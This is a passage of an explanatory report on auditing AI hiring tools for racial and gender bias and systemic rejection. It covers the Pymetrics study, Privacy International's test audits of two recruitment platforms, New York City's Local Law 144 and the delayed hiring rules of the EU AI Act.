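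On average, the models recommended 58% of a position's applicants. The records do not include employers' final decisions, so Bommasani and colleagues assume the other 42% were rejected. They reason that nobody could have read every application, since a typical position drew 2,404.

Pymetrics assesses applicants with games, unlike most matching software, so its results may not carry over to tools that read résumés. But the same calculations would work for any tool that recommends some applicants and not others. Bommasani and colleagues know of no workable way to get equivalent records from other vendors.

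### The four-fifths rule

US regulators look for adverse impact, which means that a hiring procedure selects one group much less often than another. They start by dividing the lower selection rate by the higher one. If this impact ratio is below 0.8, or four fifths, the difference is large enough to matter in practice.

The gap must also be too large to put down to luck. Let s₁ be the selection rate of the group in question and n₁ its number of applicants, let s₂ and n₂ be the same figures for the most selected group, and let p be the selection rate of the two groups combined. The test is:

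z = (s₂ − s₁) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Suppose a tool recommends 45% of one group and 60% of another, an impact ratio of 0.75. With 40 applicants in each group, the z-score is 1.34, below the 1.96 needed for statistical significance, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With 400 in each group, the z-score is 4.25 and the difference is significant.

Adverse impact can start an investigation, but it does not prove that an employer broke the law. The employer can argue that the procedure is necessary for the job, and the dispute may then depend on whether a less discriminatory one would have worked as well. Liability based on adverse impact is also less secure than it was, because a 2025 executive order called for scrutiny of it.

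### How pooling hides a disparity

A vendor with many clients can calculate one impact ratio for everything it screens or a separate ratio for each position. Here are two invented positions:

| Position | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 200 of 400 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Customer service | 240 of 400 (60%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 1.00 |
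| Both together | 440 of 800 (55%) | 270 of 500 (54%) | 0.98 |

The analyst model clearly fails the test, but the pooled ratio is almost perfect, partly because most of the Black applicants applied for the job with the higher selection rate. Even if they had split evenly between the two jobs, as the white applicants did, the pooled ratio would still have been 45/55, or 0.82.

Across all positions combined, Pymetrics' models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio is 0.90, well above the threshold. The company's researchers had published pooled results with the same conclusion. Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study, told HR Dive that the new findings surprised her.

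US guidelines judge discrimination job by job, so Bommasani and colleagues recalculated the ratios for each position with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race:

| Group | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | Missing recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 82 (10.62%) | 25.9% | 11,513 |
| Asian | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% | 29,320 |
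| Hispanic | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% | 647 |
| White | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% | 1,519 |

The last column shows how many more applicants from each group the models would have recommended in the affected positions if they had selected that group at the same rate as the most selected group. The number is larger for Asian applicants because there were far more of them.

Some of the 772 tests will produce false alarms. The counts in the table include a correction meant to keep false alarms to about 5% of the positions flagged. Without it, the number of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants rises from 82 to 136. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the uncorrected count may matter just as much in practice, because a regulator can investigate a single employer.

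The 10.62% figure covers only positions with enough Black applicants who stated their race. More than half of the 1,746 positions in the data had too few, so it is unknown whether those positions would have shown adverse impact. The rate also varied by occupation. Among positions with a recorded occupation, 8 of 48 computing and mathematical jobs showed adverse impact on Black applicants, compared with 2 of 64 sales jobs.

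Few positions had adverse impact by gender alone, with 17 disadvantaging women and one disadvantaging men. But 44% of the applications from Black women went to positions with adverse impact on Black women. That figure comes from a stricter comparison, which sets each combination of race and gender against the one with the highest selection rate. A test like TalentCLEF's, which changes gendered words in otherwise identical records, still could not have found this disparity.

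Pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model before a client uses it. An outside study, which Pymetrics funded, inspected seven models and supported that claim. The most likely explanation for the later disparities is that the applicants for a particular job differed from the people the company had used to check the model. If so, no test before release would have caught the problem.

### Rejected everywhere

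If three employers each reject 40% of applicants and decide independently, 6.4% (0.4³) of the people who apply to all three will be rejected by all of them. If the three use the same model and the same cut-off, the figure is 40%. Bommasani and colleagues call this systemic rejection. Researchers can measure it only with records of the same person's applications to several employers, which a single company's data does not include.

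Pymetrics' clients fell between these extremes. The company reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one poor performance can affect applications throughout that period. It also used 42 of its models for more than one employer, although few applicants encountered the same model twice. More often, different models evaluated the same game results similarly.

Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. Even if half the applicants to every position had been rejected, only about 0.1% of people who applied to ten would have been rejected from all of them if the decisions were independent. The 4% is only about 21 people, because 522 applied to exactly ten positions. But at every number of applications, the share of people with no recommendation was higher than independent decisions would produce, including at two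 applications, where the sample was 368,192 people.

It is harder to say how much of the excess the shared vendor caused. Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, rejections across companies matched what independent decisions would produce, but the economists had designed their applicants to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so some would be rejected repeatedly even if every employer used its own recruiter instead of software. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of applicants' quality and that this affects the finding on systemic rejection. It doesn't affect the finding on adverse impact, which doesn't depend on that measure.

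The researchers could also test what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere. Pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through its other models, which was possible because a stored set of game results always gets the same score from the same model. In the 939 usable cases, no one was rejected by all 495 models. The least successful person got 52 recommendations, though a recommendation means only that a person might read the application. Very few people apply for everything, so the researchers also limited each person to a more plausible range of jobs. It then took 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent.

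### What the vendor agreed to

This study was possible because Pymetrics chose to allow it. The agreement, which Bommasani and colleagues publish in their appendix, gave the company 30 days to review a paper before publication. Pymetrics could require them to delete confidential business information and ask for another 30 days if it wanted to patent something, but it had no right to edit or block the findings. If the findings were negative, it could start fixing the problem and have the paper describe its efforts.

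However, Pymetrics kept control of the data. The university could not pass the records to anyone else, and either side could end the agreement with 30 days' notice. Access ended on 31 December 2025, and the agreement required the university to delete its copy within 24 hours. The paper appeared in June 2026. Outsiders who doubt a number in this independent audit cannot recalculate it, and the researchers presumably can't either.

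The records also lacked race for about 60% of applicants, partly because employers decided whether Pymetrics could ask. The researchers had no names to guess it from and did not try to fill it in. They expect their counts to be too low, since many affected applicants had no recorded race and many positions fell short of the 30-person minimum. That is reasonable for the counts, but the ratios could be wrong in either direction if people who state their race tend to do better or worse in the games than people who don't.

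The data also doesn't measure whether the recommended applicants were good at their jobs, and it ends in 2022, before most of today's screening software existed. *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary for Stanford by Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, notes that vendors are now building tools with language models and agents.

Other vendors may wrongly conclude from the study that they should not collect or share data on race. Pymetrics did both and got unwelcome publicity, while competitors that did neither were left alone. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their paper will discourage voluntary sharing, and suggest that legislators consider making access compulsory. The EU already does this for online platforms with at least 45 million EU users.

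### Signing up as a customer

Auditors who cannot get a vendor's records can sometimes buy the product or get temporary access to it. For *Humanless Resources* (2026), the campaign group Privacy International signed up for free trials of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in January and February of that year.

According to Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026), staff posted ten identical advertisements for a legal officer and ten for a technologist. One employee applied to all ten legal jobs with the same CV, and another did the same for the technologist jobs. Each also sent ten applications to a single advertisement. They then applied to all ten of their respective jobs again, using CVs that ChatGPT had written from the advertisement and a list of their previous jobs.

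On Talenteria, ten identical applications with the legal officer's CV scored between 5.5 and 7.23 out of 10. The testers had set the platform to reject anyone below 6, and two of the ten scored below that, so the same candidate could have been rejected or interviewed depending on the run. On Manatal, one ChatGPT-written CV scored 55% on one attempt and 78% on another.

A benchmark that runs each query once would record either 55% or 78%, so it cannot detect this variation. The variation would also make it hard to repeat the Pymetrics simulation on such products, because there is no single score that a person would have received.

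The automatic filter rejected two technologist applications that scored 2.83 but not others with exactly the same score, and it left three legal officer applications unsorted. The software around a model can have faults like these even when the model is good, and only a test of the whole product will find them.

Privacy International also reports that both platforms scored CVs written by ChatGPT higher than the employees' own, even though the ChatGPT versions contained unfilled placeholders such as "[Degree, subject, institution – if applicable]". The cause is unclear because the employees' CVs were deliberately bare, while ChatGPT had copied the language of the advertisement. The platforms may have given higher scores for matching keywords or simply for more text, and might have done the same for a CV that a person had tailored by hand. A fairer comparison would have used a human-written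 CV of the same length with the same keywords. The test also included only two candidates, so it cannot show how often ChatGPT's CVs would score higher.

When the testers specified in Manatal that the legal officer should know at least one of the UN's official languages, the candidate's match rose from 60% to 70%, even though the CVs mentioned no language qualifications.

Manatal did not respond to the findings. Talenteria (2026) replied that the tests used an old version in a free trial, and that it had since changed its models, scoring method and controls, so that recruiters can now override a match score. It also said that human reviewers weigh the same CV differently. The studies of recruiters' inconsistency found the same, and Privacy International had no human reviewers for comparison. But an employer may well trust a score of 7.23 more than one colleague's opinion, because the score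 looks like a measurement.

Talenteria's reply also shows how quickly an audit can go out of date. The company releases a new version about once a month, and some customers connect their own OpenAI account and choose which model does the scoring. Two employers with the same product may therefore be using different models, and both may be using a version other than the one an auditor tested. Outsiders cannot rerun the old version the way they can rerun a downloadable model. An auditor could at least record the date, settings and every score, and a vendor could keep old versions available for testing.

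### Software, recruiters, or both?

Most vendors present their tools as advice and leave the decision to a recruiter. An audit of the tool alone can then miss the combined effect. Suppose that software shortlists 40% of men and 34% of women, and that a recruiter interviews 50% of the shortlisted men and 45% of the shortlisted women:

| Stage | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's shortlist | 40% | 34% | 0.85 |
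| Recruiter's choice from the shortlist | 50% | 45% | 0.90 |
| Both stages | 20% | 15.3% | 0.77 |

A hiring process can fail the four-fifths rule even when each of its stages passes. The process could also pass when the ranking stage fails, if the recruiter notices that the shortlist has few women and looks further down the ranking.

Research on real employers is divided. Bommasani and colleagues cite work in which following an algorithm's recommendations led employers to better or less conventional candidates. They also cite a 2024 study of a large company in which people using algorithmic recommendations made more discriminatory judgements than people working without them. Recruiters also do not always follow the software. In another study they cite, candidates whom a system ranked in the bottom half still made the shortlist between 18% and 31% of the time, though those searches had fewer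 applicants than those of Pymetrics' clients.

An employer could find out which effect is stronger in its own hiring by hiding the scores from a randomly chosen half of its recruiters for a few months. It would then compare each group's selection rate among recruiters who saw the scores, recruiters who didn't, and the software's own shortlist. The employer would need no outside data, but it would need to know applicants' sex or race and have enough vacancies to detect differences.

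### New York City's bias audits

New York City was the first place to require audits of hiring software. Its Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, covers tools that substantially assist or replace an employer's judgement in hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must have checked the tool within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit's results and tell candidates in the city that it uses the tool.

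The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race and by combinations of the two. The summary must also state how many people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown, a figure that would have exposed the biggest gap in the Pymetrics data. The audit does not cover age or disability. There is no pass mark, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 has met the city's requirement, although it may have trouble under federal law.

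The law allows an auditor to use records that a vendor has collected from several employers. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the city's worked example appears to pool all of these records across positions and employers. An auditor who treated Pymetrics' records this way would publish a ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants and 0.91 for Asian applicants, and readers would have no reason to suspect the 82 and 47 positions that the pooled ratios hide. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure each position separately. For small employers, this would often leave too few applicants to test, so auditors would probably have to publish pooled figures as well.

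Few employers seem to publish audit reports or notices about their hiring software. Bommasani and colleagues cite *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Wright, Muenster and others, in which student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because employers have a lot of discretion over whether their software counts as covered, and one that decides it does not can publish nothing. Outsiders cannot tell such an employer from one that has no such software or one that is ignoring the law.

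Annual audits are also less suited to products that change often. A vendor that releases a new version every month could release a dozen between audits.

### What the EU will require

The EU's AI Act, which classifies hiring software as high-risk, is broader than the New York law and covers accuracy more fully. It applies to vendors that sell in the EU even if they are based elsewhere, according to Osborne Clarke's annotated copy of the amended law, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

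Before selling a high-risk hiring system, a vendor must test it against measures and thresholds set in advance. The vendor must check its data for biases that could lead to discrimination, design the system so that people can oversee it, and state its accuracy in the instructions for use. Employers must monitor the system in operation, assign competent people to oversee it, and tell applicants that it is in use. Public bodies, including most employment services, must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it.

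Outsiders will see only part of this. Vendors have to register their systems in an EU database, and the public entry should include the instructions, which state the system's accuracy. The detailed test records go into technical documentation, which regulators can demand but the public cannot. Vendors of hiring software also carry out the conformity assessment themselves. A researcher may therefore read that a system is 90% accurate without learning which applicants the vendor tested it on. Article 4a, the rule on using sensitive data to correct bias, does not help because it bars the vendor from sharing that data.

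None of these duties applies to hiring systems yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, the date Bommasani and colleagues give, but the amending regulation that the European Parliament and Council of the EU signed on 8 July postponed them to 2 December 2027. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review.

Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A vendor that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European Commission asked for these standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management (how a vendor organises and documents its work), appeared in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

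No official benchmark for hiring software appears to exist, and the Act names no dataset, measure or minimum score for it. Unless the remaining standards set a common measure of accuracy, each vendor will choose its own, and employers will be unable to compare vendors' figures.
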